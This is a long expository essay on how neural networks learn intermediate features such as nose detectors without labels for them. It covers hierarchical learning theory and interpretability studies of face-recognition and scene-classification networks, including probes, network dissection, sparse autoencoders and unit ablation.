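Ignoring constant factors, a method with fixed features needs about $d^2$ examples, or 100 million, to do better than guessing. A network with one hidden layer can find the 100 features with about $d^{1.5}$ examples, or one million. It can then only roughly approximate the rest of the task, and the next improvement requires about $d^3$ examples, or a trillion. With a second hidden layer, the network can also learn $h$ and then only has to fit a curve in one variable, so a million examples are enough for the whole task.

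The proof again uses a simpler procedure than ordinary training. It updates the first layer on fresh batches of data, takes one large, specially scaled step on the second, and fits the last by regression. The full proof covers only a single $h$ to which all the features contribute equally, and it requires particular statistical relationships between the features and the label. Dandi and colleagues also simulated training all the layers together by ordinary backpropagation, which the proof doesn't cover. The results suggested that the same reduction from many variables to few takes place.

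Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, offer a more general rule that researchers can calculate for real data. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, let $z$ be the list of numbers that the current layer computes for an example. The rule uses the matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{examples}} y\, z z^{\top}$$

Each entry measures how well the product of two units' outputs, or the square of one unit's output, correlates with the label. The next layer keeps the directions with the largest effects and the direction whose own output correlates best with the label. It passes these through random nonlinear functions, and the calculation repeats one layer higher.

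The rule approximates early gradient descent when all initial weights are tiny and those in later layers are smaller still. According to the theory, a feature emerges when its true correlation with the label is larger than the strongest correlation that any remaining candidate could show by chance. This chance correlation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, but grows with the number of candidates.

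The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, with the task of telling animals from vehicles. They calculated the directions from samples of different sizes and compared them with those from 60,000 images. Individual directions became stable near the predicted sample sizes. When applied to pixels, the rule produced filters for colours and edges, and the features in later layers responded to more specific patterns.

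The sample-size test is stronger evidence for the rule's predictions than about how ordinary networks learn, because the directions it used came from the rule rather than from gradient descent. In a separate comparison, networks trained one layer at a time developed similar features in the expected order, but the clear steps from one layer to the next disappeared when all the layers trained together.

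### A detectable signal at each layer

In the results of Cagnetta, Ren and both Dandi papers, a network can learn an intermediate feature that has no label of its own if the feature gives a signal about the training label that is larger than the noise in the training set. This signal has to be detectable in what the layers below already compute. It may be undetectable in the pixels and become detectable once an earlier layer has found simpler features.

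Training requires much more data when the signal is weaker. With $n$ examples, two unrelated quantities typically show a chance correlation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the number of examples needed to detect a real correlation grows roughly as the inverse square of its size. In the earlier example, where eyebrow shape left nose width with a tenth of its correlation, detecting what remains would take about a hundred times as many photographs.

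Ren and colleagues add two requirements. The signal has to be clean enough that training a lower layer doesn't fit patterns belonging to higher layers, and it has to distinguish the features well enough for the next layer to use them. They present the three conditions as jointly sufficient for learning one layer at a time, but don't claim they are necessary.

### When no part gives a signal alone

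An exclusive-or label violates the condition in its simplest form. Such a label depends on whether two parts match:

| Nose | Eyebrows | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | Thick | A |
| Narrow | Thin | A |
| Wide | Thin | B |
| Narrow | Thick | B |

If all four combinations are equally common, half of the wide noses are in group A and half in group B. The same is true of narrow noses and of both kinds of eyebrows. Neither feature alone is therefore correlated with the group, although the two together determine it. In the earlier weight-update example, a correlation of zero would give the nose-width unit no signal to grow.

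Pairs of parts can still give a signal. Suppose the network already has nose width as $x_1$ and eyebrow thickness as $x_2$, each +1 or −1, so that the label is $y = x_1 x_2$. The matrix in the rule of Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues is then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its two main directions are $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. The first is zero when the parts differ and the second is zero when they match, so either one determines the group.

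This also helps explain how the small network of Rumelhart and colleagues learned to recognise symmetrical rows. The first and last inputs match in all eight symmetrical rows but in only 24 of the 56 others, so whether they match is evidence about whether the row is symmetrical.

The problem is harder when the network has to build the parts first. Suppose nose width is the product of two pixels, $p_1 p_2$, and eyebrow thickness is $p_3 p_4$. The label is then $p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4$, and no pixel or pair of pixels has any correlation with it. Training therefore gives the first layer no detectable signal to compute nose width, and without nose width the second layer can't learn to combine it with eyebrow thickness. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* gives a related example, in which the label depends on the sign of the product of three hidden features. This example violates the assumptions of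 the paper's theorem.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested an extreme version of their model whose rules made every patch equally common in every class. The strings still consisted of parts within parts, and the networks still had enough layers. But accuracy stayed close to guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings, particularly with vocabularies of more than two symbols. So a hierarchy alone is not enough for gradient descent to learn the parts.

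Extra labels can supply the missing signal. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) studies data in which every example comes with all its labels, from simple to complex. The simplest labels are simple functions of the input, and each more complex label is a simple function of simpler ones. Daniely proves that a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the one before, can learn all the labels when trained one layer at a time, even though the training procedure has no information about which labels are simple. The required number of examples and network size grow only polynomially, and the hierarchy can be much deeper than in earlier proofs of this kind.

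With labels for nose width and eyebrow thickness, the network can learn each part from its own label and then combine them, which makes the exclusive-or easy. This theorem doesn't explain how a network learns a nose detector from identity alone, because it assumes the training data include labels for noses. The proof also uses an unusual loss and restricts the final layer to a special form. Daniely leaves open whether gradient descent on neural networks can learn such hierarchies when each example has only one label.

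### What the condition predicts about noses

Identity labels make nose width much easier to learn than an exclusive-or does, because a person has the same nose in every photograph. Suppose the four combinations in the table belong to four different people with equal numbers of photographs. A wide nose raises the probability of two of them from 25% to 50% each and rules out the other two. Nose width stops helping to predict the label only if the label groups people with opposite nose widths together, as groups A and B do.

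FaceNet's triplet loss looks more like an exclusive-or, because whether two photographs show the same person depends on whether their features match. However, the network applies the same weights to both photographs, and the loss compares the results. If a unit outputs $wx$ for a nose of width $x$, its average contribution to the difference between the two squared distances in the loss is

$$-2w^2\left(\overline{x_a x_p} - \overline{x_a x_n}\right)$$

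where $a$, $p$ and $n$ are the anchor, the positive and the negative. This lowers the loss whenever noses are more alike in photographs of the same person than in photographs of different people. It is a simplified calculation that ignores the rescaling of the embedding and the selection of hard triplets, and the theorems above don't cover this loss.

The Random Hierarchy Model also gives a rough estimate of how many photographs a face network might need. Taigman and colleagues trained DeepFace on 4.4 million photographs of 4,030 people. For that many people, the estimate is about 2.1 million photographs with eight versions and three levels, or 13.6 million with 15 versions and three levels. Nobody has measured how many versions or levels faces have, so these figures mainly show how sensitive the estimate is to the number of versions.

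The estimate may also be too high, because a nose shape is related to many identities at once. Cagnetta and colleagues note that an algorithm could find interchangeable versions with about $\sqrt{n_c}\,m^L$ examples if it compared how often each patch appears across all classes together. With eight versions and three levels, that would be about 32,500 photographs for 4,030 people. They leave open whether ordinary training of deep networks can match this.

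The Random Hierarchy Model suggests that a face-recognition network will learn separate features for different kinds of nose, like the filters for wide and narrow noses in the previous section, rather than a general nose detector. In the model, a network learns to ignore differences that don't matter to the class. A network that identifies people can therefore ignore changes in the lighting on a nose, but it must still distinguish a wide nose from a narrow one.

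A network that distinguishes faces from cars and dogs does not need to tell most human noses apart, so the theory gives a more direct reason to expect a general nose detector in it than in a network trained to tell people apart.

Every face has a nose, so detecting one gives no information about identity. In the procedure of Ren and colleagues, each layer has to predict the label directly, so a layer that only located noses would receive no useful signal. When all the layers train together, an error signal from later layers could strengthen a nose locator because locating the nose helps those layers measure it. The previous section's argument that measuring a nose may require finding it depends on later layers influencing earlier ones in this way, which these proofs do not cover.

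### How far faces resemble the model

In the Random Hierarchy Model, every part has a fixed place, every version of a part is equally common, and the rules have no exceptions. In real photos, noses vary in position and angle, some shapes are more common than others, and glasses or shadows can hide features. The assumption that a patch can stand for only one part is also doubtful at small scales, where a dark patch could be a nostril, a pupil or a shadow.

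Cagnetta and colleagues calculate that sharing filters across positions saves no examples in the first training step, because it reduces the signal and the noise by the same factor. In their model, the places are fixed and a patch has a different relationship to the class at each one, so averaging over them weakens the signal. A nose that moves around the picture still belongs to the same person, so the calculation doesn't rule out the benefit described in the previous section. For artificial languages, however, *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) predicts that convolutional networks have access to stronger correlations than transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and therefore improve faster during training. Experiments on the artificial data supported the prediction.

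Evidence that real images have the required structure is limited. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated that a network would need between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples to learn CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, if the images had three levels and 5 to 15 versions. Modern networks need a comparable number. However, the researchers chose the numbers of levels and versions because they seemed reasonable and did not measure them in the images, so the agreement is only a rough check. CIFAR-10 also requires a network to separate broad categories, whereas face recognition depends on small differences between objects with the same parts.

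Even if faces have a suitable hierarchy, the learned parts may not be the ones people name. Ren and colleagues note that recovering the original rules exactly from inputs and labels is generally impossible, and that a network needs only features from which later layers can recover the relevant distinctions. Their proof also assumes the network is given the correct boundaries between patches. A face network has to find these boundaries itself, and a patch covering the bridge of the nose and the inner ends of the eyebrows might predict identity better than the whole nose.

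The low-degree filtering theory gives another reason not to expect a single nose unit. In this theory, early training amplifies the useful directions within each unit's random starting weights, so different units end up with different mixtures of the same directions.

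## What has been found inside trained face networks

Training a network to identify faces could produce a general nose detector, separate features for different kinds of nose, or information about noses spread across many units. Researchers examining the internal activity of trained face networks have found information about noses in several of them, but few units that respond specifically to noses. The clearest examples of filters that respond to the nose come from networks whose designers added extra loss terms to produce such filters.

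### Covering noses in photographs of dogs

In an early experiment, described in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a convolutional object classifier to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. The labels gave only the category. They then covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs facing the camera and measured how the activity in one layer changed.

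For photograph $i$, let $x_i$ be the layer's activity for the original and $\tilde{x}_i$ its activity after the covering. The change is $\epsilon_i = x_i - \tilde{x}_i$, and the researchers compared the changes for every pair of dogs:

$$\Delta = \sum_{i \neq j} H\big(\text{sign}(\epsilon_i),\, \text{sign}(\epsilon_j)\big)$$

Here $H$ measures how many units changed in different directions in the two photographs. A low total means that covering the part affects the layer similarly whichever dog is in the picture, as one would expect if some units represent that part in every dog.

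In the fifth layer, the last convolutional one, covering an eye or the nose had more consistent effects than covering random parts of the picture. In the seventh layer, just before the output, this difference almost disappeared. Zeiler and Fergus suggested that the top layers may be distinguishing between dog breeds.

The fifth layer therefore contained information about noses. But the measure adds up changes across the whole layer, so it can't show whether any one unit detects noses. Five photographs are also a small sample. And an object classifier has a more direct reason to detect noses than a face-recognition network does, as the previous section explained.

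### Matching units with parts of the face

Network Dissection, a method first developed for networks that classify objects and scenes, examines units one at a time. It compares the area $A$ where a unit responds most strongly with the area $M$ that a labelled concept, such as a nose, covers in the same image. The score is the overlap divided by the total area that the two cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap M|}{|A \cup M|}$$

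If a unit responds over 100 pixels, the nose covers 60, and the two regions overlap on 40, the score is $40/120$, or 0.33. The method assigns each unit to the concept with the highest score, and treats the unit as uninterpretable if that score is below 0.04.

This method is harder to apply to faces because several concepts, such as a nose, a pointy nose and a wrinkled nose, can occupy the same pixels. Teotia, Lapedriza and Ostadabbas (2022), in *Interpreting Face Inference Models using Hierarchical Network Dissection*, therefore added steps to it. They assembled 24,632 images of 38 local concepts, four of which concern the nose: the nose itself, a big nose, a pointy nose and the muscle movement that wrinkles the nose. Another 11,000 images covered 12 global concepts, such as age groups and skin tones. For the local concepts, a program located landmarks on each face and drew an ellipse around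 the relevant area.

The method first checks whether a unit favours any of the global concepts. It then uses overlap to find the region of the face that the unit matches best, and scores each concept $k$ in that region:

$$S_k = \text{IoU}_k \cdot \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{n} R_n\, a_n$$

The sum runs over the $N_k$ images that show the concept. Here $a_n$ is the unit's strongest response to image $n$, and $R_n$ is the rank of that response, where the strongest response has the highest rank. The method divides each concept's score by the total for the region to get the concept's share, then pairs the unit with every concept whose share is more than 1.5 times the average. With four nose concepts, the average share is 25%, so a concept needs more than 37.5%.

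Teotia and colleagues applied this to late layers of two networks trained to identify people. The first, a version of FaceNet trained on the large VGGFace2 collection, reached 99.6% on Labeled Faces in the Wild and had units for most of the local concepts. The second, which they trained on about 100,000 photographs from the FairFace collection, reached about 87% and had units for only a narrow set of concepts, mostly ones that cover a large area. In both networks, more units matched the cheeks than any other region. The researchers found very few nose concepts across all six networks in the study, which included four trained to estimate age, gender, beauty or smiling.

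The shortage of nose units may partly reflect the scoring method. Suppose a unit responds over a whole face of 1,000 pixels, of which the cheeks cover 250 and the nose 60. Its score is 0.25 for the cheeks and 0.06 for the nose, so the method assigns it to the cheeks even though it responds to both. If the list of concepts left out the cheeks and every other large part, the same unit would count as a nose unit, because 0.06 is above the original cutoff of 0.04. Teotia and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in overlap scores, which favour concepts with large areas.

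One of their experiments gives better evidence that training produces units for whatever part of the face helps with the task. They trained several gender classifiers on photographs in which they controlled who wore glasses. Half of the men and half of the women wore them in the balanced set, while all the men and none of the women did in the most extreme set, so a classifier could get every answer right there by detecting glasses. As the sets became less balanced, more units matched the eye region and fewer matched the cheeks. The number of units for glasses stayed about the same until the most extreme set, where it was more than three times the number in the balanced classifier. The labels gave only gender, so the units near the eyes appeared because they helped to predict it. A nose detector in a face network would have to arise in the same way.

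The few units that matched nose concepts are candidate nose detectors, judging by their selectivity. To confirm that they detect noses, researchers would also have to move the nose within the image and silence the units.

*Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* examines identity-selective units, whose responses differ between people, and reports that they corresponded to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. When the researchers plotted photographs according to the activity of these units, photographs of the same person formed clusters, which did not happen with the other units. This result shows that units useful for identity draw on the nose among other parts, but it does not show that any one of them responds to the nose alone.

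### Predicting nose shape from a single number

Researchers can also test what a unit's response predicts. In *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, Diniz and Schwartz (2021) trained six copies of a 50-layer network to identify people, each from a different random start. They then used the activity in each layer to try to predict 40 yes-or-no attributes, including gender, glasses, "big nose" and "pointy nose".

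Some layers produce more than 800,000 numbers per photograph, too many for an ordinary classifier to handle. The researchers compressed each layer's output to eight weighted combinations chosen to predict the attribute, and trained a simple classifier on those. They also used the weights to find the most informative filters and single cells (a cell is one position in one filter's map). The classifiers learned from equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so a classifier with no useful information should be right about half the time.

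| Attribute | Network retrained on attributes | Best layer | Best filter | Best cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 98.2% | 97.7% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Glasses | 99.5% | 98.3% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| Hat | 98.9% | 97.5% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| Big nose | 83.9% | 72.6% | 69.6% | 68.7% |
| Pointy nose | 76.6% | 65.3% | 62.6% | 65.3% |
| Average of all 40 | 90.2% | 83.1% | 79.5% | 77.4% |

A single cell could predict gender, glasses or hats with more than 96% accuracy, although nobody had trained the network on any of them. Single cells did much worse on noses. Compared with the network after it was retrained to predict these attributes, the best cell was 15 percentage points less accurate for big noses and 11 points less accurate for pointy ones, but only 2 points less accurate for gender. Inconsistent labels may explain some of the low accuracy, since even the retrained network was wrong about pointy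 noses almost a quarter of the time. People probably disagree more about whether a nose is pointy than about whether someone is wearing a hat.

These results show that the network contained some information about nose shape. They can't show whether it had a general nose detector, because the attributes describe kinds of nose and every face has a nose. Each cell also has a fixed place in the image, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the response would move with the nose. The results fit better with the theoretical suggestion that identity training favours features for different kinds of nose, though 69% accuracy is weak support for a dedicated feature.

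Diniz and Schwartz also found that a classifier given a whole layer could predict many attributes about as well from the first few layers as from later ones. They suggest that early layers may already represent these attributes, or may contain so many numbers that a classifier can extract almost any simple attribute from them. The second possibility applies to probes in general. Even before the network has computed anything, the pixels of a photograph contain enough information to tell whether a nose is big.

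Accuracy fell with depth for some attributes, including blur, narrow eyes and pale skin (a label that the researchers think often reflects bright lighting). These can change between two photographs of the same person, so discarding them could help a network identify people. The shape of a nose is more stable. The researchers also found that some of the most informative units for glasses responded most when glasses were absent. Searching only for units that respond strongly to noses could therefore miss units that carry the same information by responding less when a nose is present.

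### Identity spread across the top layer

Diniz and Schwartz searched every layer of their network for the cell that best predicted gender and found one that was 96% accurate. Parde and colleagues averaged over all 512 units in the top layer of their network and found that gender explained less than half a percent of the variation in an average unit. Diniz and Schwartz also found that a handful of cells did almost as well as the whole layer in the middle of the network, but much worse than the whole layer in the last layers. They suggest that the last layers specialise in identity and spread each attribute over many units. If a face network has a unit for noses, the middle layers are therefore a better place to look for it than the embedding.

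The network that Parde and colleagues studied could still identify people well from 16 randomly chosen top-layer units, about 3% of the layer. They tested this on 22,357 images of 3,531 people, with 50 random samples of units at each sample size, and it made little difference which units a sample contained.

This could happen because the units are near copies of one another, so that any few of them would do, or because each carries a different clue to identity. The researchers conclude that the clues are different, because the responses of different units were almost uncorrelated, with 95% of the correlations between −0.17 and 0.17. Each unit also carried a good deal of information about identity. Differences between people explained an average of 69% of the variation in a unit's response, and at least 66% for every unit.

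This makes a single essential nose unit in the top layer unlikely. A sample of 16 of the 512 units would include any particular unit only about 3% of the time, so if recognition depended on one unit, most samples would have done badly. Many units may still each depend a little on the nose. Parde and colleagues measured identity, gender and viewpoint, so their study found neither a nose detector nor nose information, but it is relevant to where such information could be.

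The researchers also used principal component analysis to find the directions along which embeddings vary most. This method finds the direction with the greatest variation, then the direction at right angles to it with the greatest remaining variation, and so on. Identity information was mostly in the first 150 or so directions, gender information mainly between about the 150th and the 200th, and viewpoint information in later directions. These directions partly separated kinds of information that individual units mixed.

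### Training filters to attach to parts

Even a convolutional filter that produces a map may not respond consistently to one part of the face. In *Towards Interpretable Face Recognition*, Yin, Tran and colleagues recorded where 320 filters near the end of a face network responded most strongly in 1,000 photographs. They corrected for pose by converting each location to the matching point on a frontal face.

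In a network trained on identity alone, the location of a typical filter's strongest response varied from photograph to photograph with a standard deviation of about 26 pixels, in images 96 pixels wide. Yin and colleagues conclude that the filters were not attached to particular parts. The 26 pixels are an average over 320 filters, so a few filters could still have been more local. The filters' average locations were all close to the centre of the image because the responses were scattered across the face. The nose is also near the centre, so these averages could be mistaken for evidence of nose filters.

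This seems to conflict with the many units that Teotia and colleagues matched with parts of the face. The two studies examined different networks and used different standards. A filter can overlap with the cheeks enough to be labeled "cheeks" even if its strongest response moves around the face.

Yin and colleagues then added losses that encourage filters to specialise. The main one penalises filters that respond in the same places. If $\psi_i$ is the map of filter $i$, the penalty is

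$$L_{\text{response}} = \sum_{i \neq j} \left( \frac{\langle \psi_i, \psi_j \rangle}{\lVert \psi_i \rVert\, \lVert \psi_j \rVert} \right)^2$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two maps. It is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they never respond in the same place. Before calculating the penalty, the researchers kept only the 24 strongest of the 576 values in each map and blurred the result slightly, which pushes the peaks further apart. A similar penalty on the filters' weights makes the network less likely to learn the same filter twice.

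They also trained the network on pairs of photographs, one of them with a small rectangle covering part of the face. Let $f_i(I)$ be the $i$th number in the embedding of the original and $f_i(\hat{I})$ the same number for the covered version. The loss is

$$L_{\text{feature}} = \sum_i \tau_i\, \lvert f_i(I) - f_i(\hat{I}) \rvert$$

where $\tau_i$ is 1 for the numbers that changed least and 0 for the rest. In the main version, 260 of the 320 numbers had to stay nearly the same, and the other 60 could change. The covering therefore affects only a small group of filters, as it would if each filter handled one part of the face. When the researchers required all 320 numbers to stay the same, accuracy on a standard set of photographs called IJB-A fell from 79.2% to 74.6%.

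With both kinds of loss, the standard deviation of the strongest responses' positions fell to about 13 pixels, and the average locations of different filters were almost three times as spread out as before. Heat maps showed individual filters responding to the same part of the face across different people and poses. The network received no labels identifying noses, although the researchers used facial landmarks to place the rectangles.

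The next table gives the share of same-person pairs that each network accepted at the threshold where it also accepted 1% of different-person pairs. The researchers tested two designs, a small network called CASIA-Net and the larger ResNet50.

| Test photographs | CASIA-Net | With added losses | ResNet50 | With added losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 74.3% | 79.3% | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| IJB-C | 87.1% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 95.8% |
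| IJB-A, artificially covered | 61.8% | 76.2% | 93.0% | 94.2% |

CASIA-Net improved, but most of its gain on IJB-A came from training on covered faces. The original network reached 78.9% when it was trained on the same covered photographs without the added losses. ResNet50 was about equally accurate on ordinary photographs with and without part-specific filters. Evidently, tying filters to parts doesn't have to harm recognition, and a network can recognise people equally well without it. This is to be expected if, as argued earlier, many different internal solutions have nearly the same identity loss.

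Some of the specialised filters responded most strongly around the nose. Yin and colleagues used these "nose filters" alone to search for a person's other photograph in a collection of 300 images, two for each of 150 people. The best match was the right person 69% of the time, compared with 71% for eye filters and 58% for mouth filters. Guessing would succeed about once in 300 attempts. The nose filters therefore carry a lot of information about identity, and they are the closest thing to nose detectors in any of these studies. However, they were produced by training with extra losses, so they don't show that identity training alone produces such filters.

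### Directions for noses

Even if no single unit is specific to noses, a direction in the embedding may be. Researchers can find such a direction by training a probe to separate images that show a concept from random images. *Latent Feature Alignment* (2025), a study of bias in face recognition, describes this approach and notes that human-defined concepts often correspond to directions rather than single units.

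The approach is harder to apply to noses because every face has one, and people with similar noses may also have similar eyes or skin. Plesh, Križaj and colleagues avoided this problem in *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* by editing the photographs. They cut the nose out of one person's photograph and blended it into another person's face, leaving the rest of the face unchanged. They repeated this for many pairs, giving each face many different noses.

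Let $t_{m,k}$ be the embedding of face $m$ with the nose from photograph $k$. The researchers subtracted the average embedding for each face:

$$\mu_m = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_k t_{m,k}, \qquad d_{m,k} = t_{m,k} - \mu_m$$

To see why this isolates the nose, suppose the embedding is the sum of a contribution $a_m$ from the face and a contribution $b_k$ from the nose. The average for the face is $a_m + \bar{b}$. Subtracting it cancels $a_m$ and leaves $d_{m,k} = b_k - \bar{b}$. In a real network, the effect of a nose may also depend on the face around it, and then some influence of the face remains. Principal component analysis of the differences gives the directions in which the embedding changes most when only the nose changes.

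Plesh and colleagues checked what each direction means by adding a multiple of it to a person's embedding and using a separate network, trained to reconstruct faces from embeddings, to turn the result into a picture. They did this for three face-recognition networks, two trained with a softmax loss and one with ArcFace. In each network, they found directions that changed local properties of the face. They show three nose directions per network, each labelled by the change it appears to produce.

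This is direct evidence that the embedding contains information about the nose, and it goes further than a probe because the researchers changed the nose and saw the embedding change as a result. Part of that change could come from skin colour or lighting transferred with the donor nose. The directions measure how one nose differs from another, not whether a nose is present.

Finding such directions doesn't prove that the network sets aside a separate part of its embedding for noses, because the calculation returns leading directions whenever changing the nose affects the embedding at all. If the network mixed nose width with eye shape, the leading nose direction might also change the eyes. The reconstructed pictures allow a visual check for this, but the network that draws them has learned what plausible faces look like and could hide some of the mixing.

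Straight directions also don't capture everything. When Plesh and colleagues fitted linear models to head angle and lighting angle, the results differed considerably between networks, probably because some of these properties follow curved paths through the embedding space. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) describes a space that has structure at several scales and is influenced by facial attributes such as hair colour and image attributes such as contrast, although the training labels give only identity.

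### Sparse autoencoders

The nose directions came from researchers who had decided in advance to look for noses. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without being told which concepts to find. It is a second, small network that converts an embedding into a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time, and then rebuilds the embedding from them. In its simplest form, it computes

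$$f = \max(0,\, Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Vf + c$$

where $x$ is the embedding, $f$ the list of features and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights to lower

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. Each column of $V$ is a direction in the embedding, so the autoencoder expresses every face as a sum of a limited number of directions. The method assumes that the embedding represents many more features than it has dimensions, which is possible if few are active at once.

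In *FaceMINT*, Rot, Jutreša and colleagues trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of two face networks, the convolutional AdaFace and the transformer-based SwinFace. The autoencoders expanded each embedding from 512 numbers to 65,536 features, of which between 200 and 941 were active for a typical face. The researchers then inspected the photographs that most strongly activated particular features, and accepted an interpretation if two people working independently agreed on it.

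The features identified included infants, baseball caps, eyeglasses, bald white men, squinting, red cheeks and a large forehead. None was a nose, and the closest was nasolabial folds, the lines that run from the sides of the nose to the corners of the mouth.

The absence of a nose feature from these results is weak evidence that none exists. The researchers sampled 200 features from each autoencoder, about 0.3% of the total, all active in between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 photographs. A general nose detector should be active in nearly every photograph, so this selection would have excluded it, though it could have included a feature for an unusual kind of nose. The researchers also looked at some features that were active in more than a tenth of the photographs, but found no recognisable pattern in most of them.

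Such a feature might also be hard for people to recognise. Rot and colleagues showed 89 people the photographs that most strongly activated a feature and asked what they had in common. About 98% of people gave an answer that matched the researchers' label for infants, and 96% did for covered mouths, but only 25% did for squinting, 19% for red cheeks and 17% for a large forehead. People evidently notice unusual objects and age more readily than variations in a part that everyone has, which suggests that many would overlook a slightly wide nose.

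The researchers then tested their interpretations by editing photographs. They removed caps, glasses, beards and bindis (forehead marks), and gave hair to bald men. The activation of the matching features almost always fell sharply. For caps, the average fell from 1.52 to zero. The number of active features hardly changed, going from 942 to 941 for caps, which the researchers take as a sign that the edit switched off the intended feature and left the rest active.

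Much more than the cap feature seems to have changed in the same experiment. The average cosine between the embeddings before and after removing a cap was 0.68, an angle of about 47 degrees. With this autoencoder, about 941 features were active at once, with an average activation of about 1.9. The cap feature was weaker than that average, so its loss alone is unlikely to turn the embedding so far. Many other features must have become stronger or weaker while the number of active features stayed about the same. Some of this change is expected, since removing a cap reveals hair and forehead.

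### Information and use

In the photo-editing test, the researchers changed the picture and watched what the feature did. This shows that the feature responds to something visible in it, but not that the feature affects recognition.

The distinction between what a probe can read and what the network uses matters most inside the network. Suppose a unit in a middle layer responds perfectly to wide noses, but every connection leading out of it has a weight of zero. A probe could predict nose width perfectly from this unit, yet removing the unit would not change the network's output. Diniz and Schwartz argue that hats and glasses must be relevant to recognising people because they are easy to read from their network. They may be right, since many people have accessories they wear often, but probe accuracy alone doesn't show this. Probes also found lighting in the embedding that Hill and colleagues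 studied.

In the embedding itself, information and use are closer together, because a comparison between two faces includes every direction. For a direction $w$ of length one, the squared distance between two embeddings splits into two parts:

$$\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert^2 = \big(w \cdot (x_1 - x_2)\big)^2 + \text{the squared distance in all other directions}$$

If two strangers' embeddings are at right angles, their squared distance is 2. If the embeddings differ by 0.2 along a nose direction, that difference accounts for 0.04 of the squared distance, or 2%. The more faces differ along a direction, the more it affects the comparison. Plesh and colleagues use similar reasoning to suggest that the nose direction with the most variation matters most for matching.

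But a direction can affect the comparison without improving it. Differences in lighting also add to the distance, making two photographs of the same person look less alike. A nose direction helps only if values along it vary more between people than between photographs of one person. Removing the direction, as in the test described in the first section, would show whether it helps.

Sparse autoencoders make this kind of intervention possible without editing any photographs. If $v_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, changing the feature from $f_i$ to $f_i'$ gives the edited embedding

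$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,v_i$$

Researchers have used edits of this kind to change semantic features in the embeddings of convolutional and transformer face networks, with negligible impact on identity matching. These experiments intervene on the features themselves, so they go beyond showing that the information is present. But the negligible impact on matching, though desirable in a tool for editing attributes, is evidence against the edited features being sub-skills that the networks use to recognize people.

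Editing the embedding also can't test a detector in an earlier layer, because the only step left after the embedding is to calculate a distance. A unit that locates noses would act in the middle of the network, where later layers could use the location to measure the nose. To test such a unit, researchers would have to silence it before the network computes the embedding, then check how well the network distinguishes people who differ mainly in their noses.

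## Skills that appear in networks trained for a different task

The closest tested parallel to the nose example comes from a network trained to classify scenes. Researchers silenced units inside it and checked which scenes it then misclassified. Its training labels name only the kind of place, such as a ski resort or an airfield, not the objects in the picture, much as identity labels name a person without mentioning the nose.

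### Object detectors in a scene classifier

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They scored its units with Network Dissection, the overlap method that Teotia and colleagues later adapted to faces. A separate program outlined 1,825 possible concepts in the test photographs. A unit counted as active wherever its output was in the top 1% of its values across all photographs and positions.

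The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, units matched only 28 kinds of object but 25 kinds of part. The variety of part detectors peaked slightly earlier in the network than the variety of object detectors, as one would expect if the network builds object detectors from part detectors.

One unit responded to airplanes. Five of the scene labels relate to aviation, among them "runway" and "hangar", but none is for airplanes, and photographs of these places don't always contain an airplane. The overlap between the unit's active area and the outlined airplanes was only 9%, partly because every unit is, by definition, active over 1% of all positions. If airplanes covered 0.1% of the positions, even a perfect detector could not score above 10%. Bau and colleagues also tested the unit on ImageNet,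 a collection of labelled photographs of objects that the network had not seen in training. A simple threshold on the unit's strongest response separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

To test whether the network uses such units, the researchers set units to zero one at a time, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell each kind of scene from all the others. They ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt performance on training photographs, then removed whole groups and measured the effect on new photographs. For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

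| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Ski resort against all other scenes (chance 50%) | Choosing among all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing four units out of 512 eliminated more than half of the network's advantage over guessing on ski resorts, and removing 20 eliminated almost 90% of it. With only those 20 units left, the network kept most of its ability to recognise ski resorts but lost nearly all of its ability to recognise other scenes. The other scenes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on it to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

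Bau and colleagues chose units whose removal reduced accuracy, so some loss was certain. But the loss could have been spread over many more units, and the units they found need not have responded to things found at ski resorts. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) had instead started with what a unit responds to, and found that removing a unit that responded to beds greatly damaged recognition of scenes with beds. This work answered an earlier suggestion, based on accuracy over all classes together, that highly selective units may be useless or even harmful.

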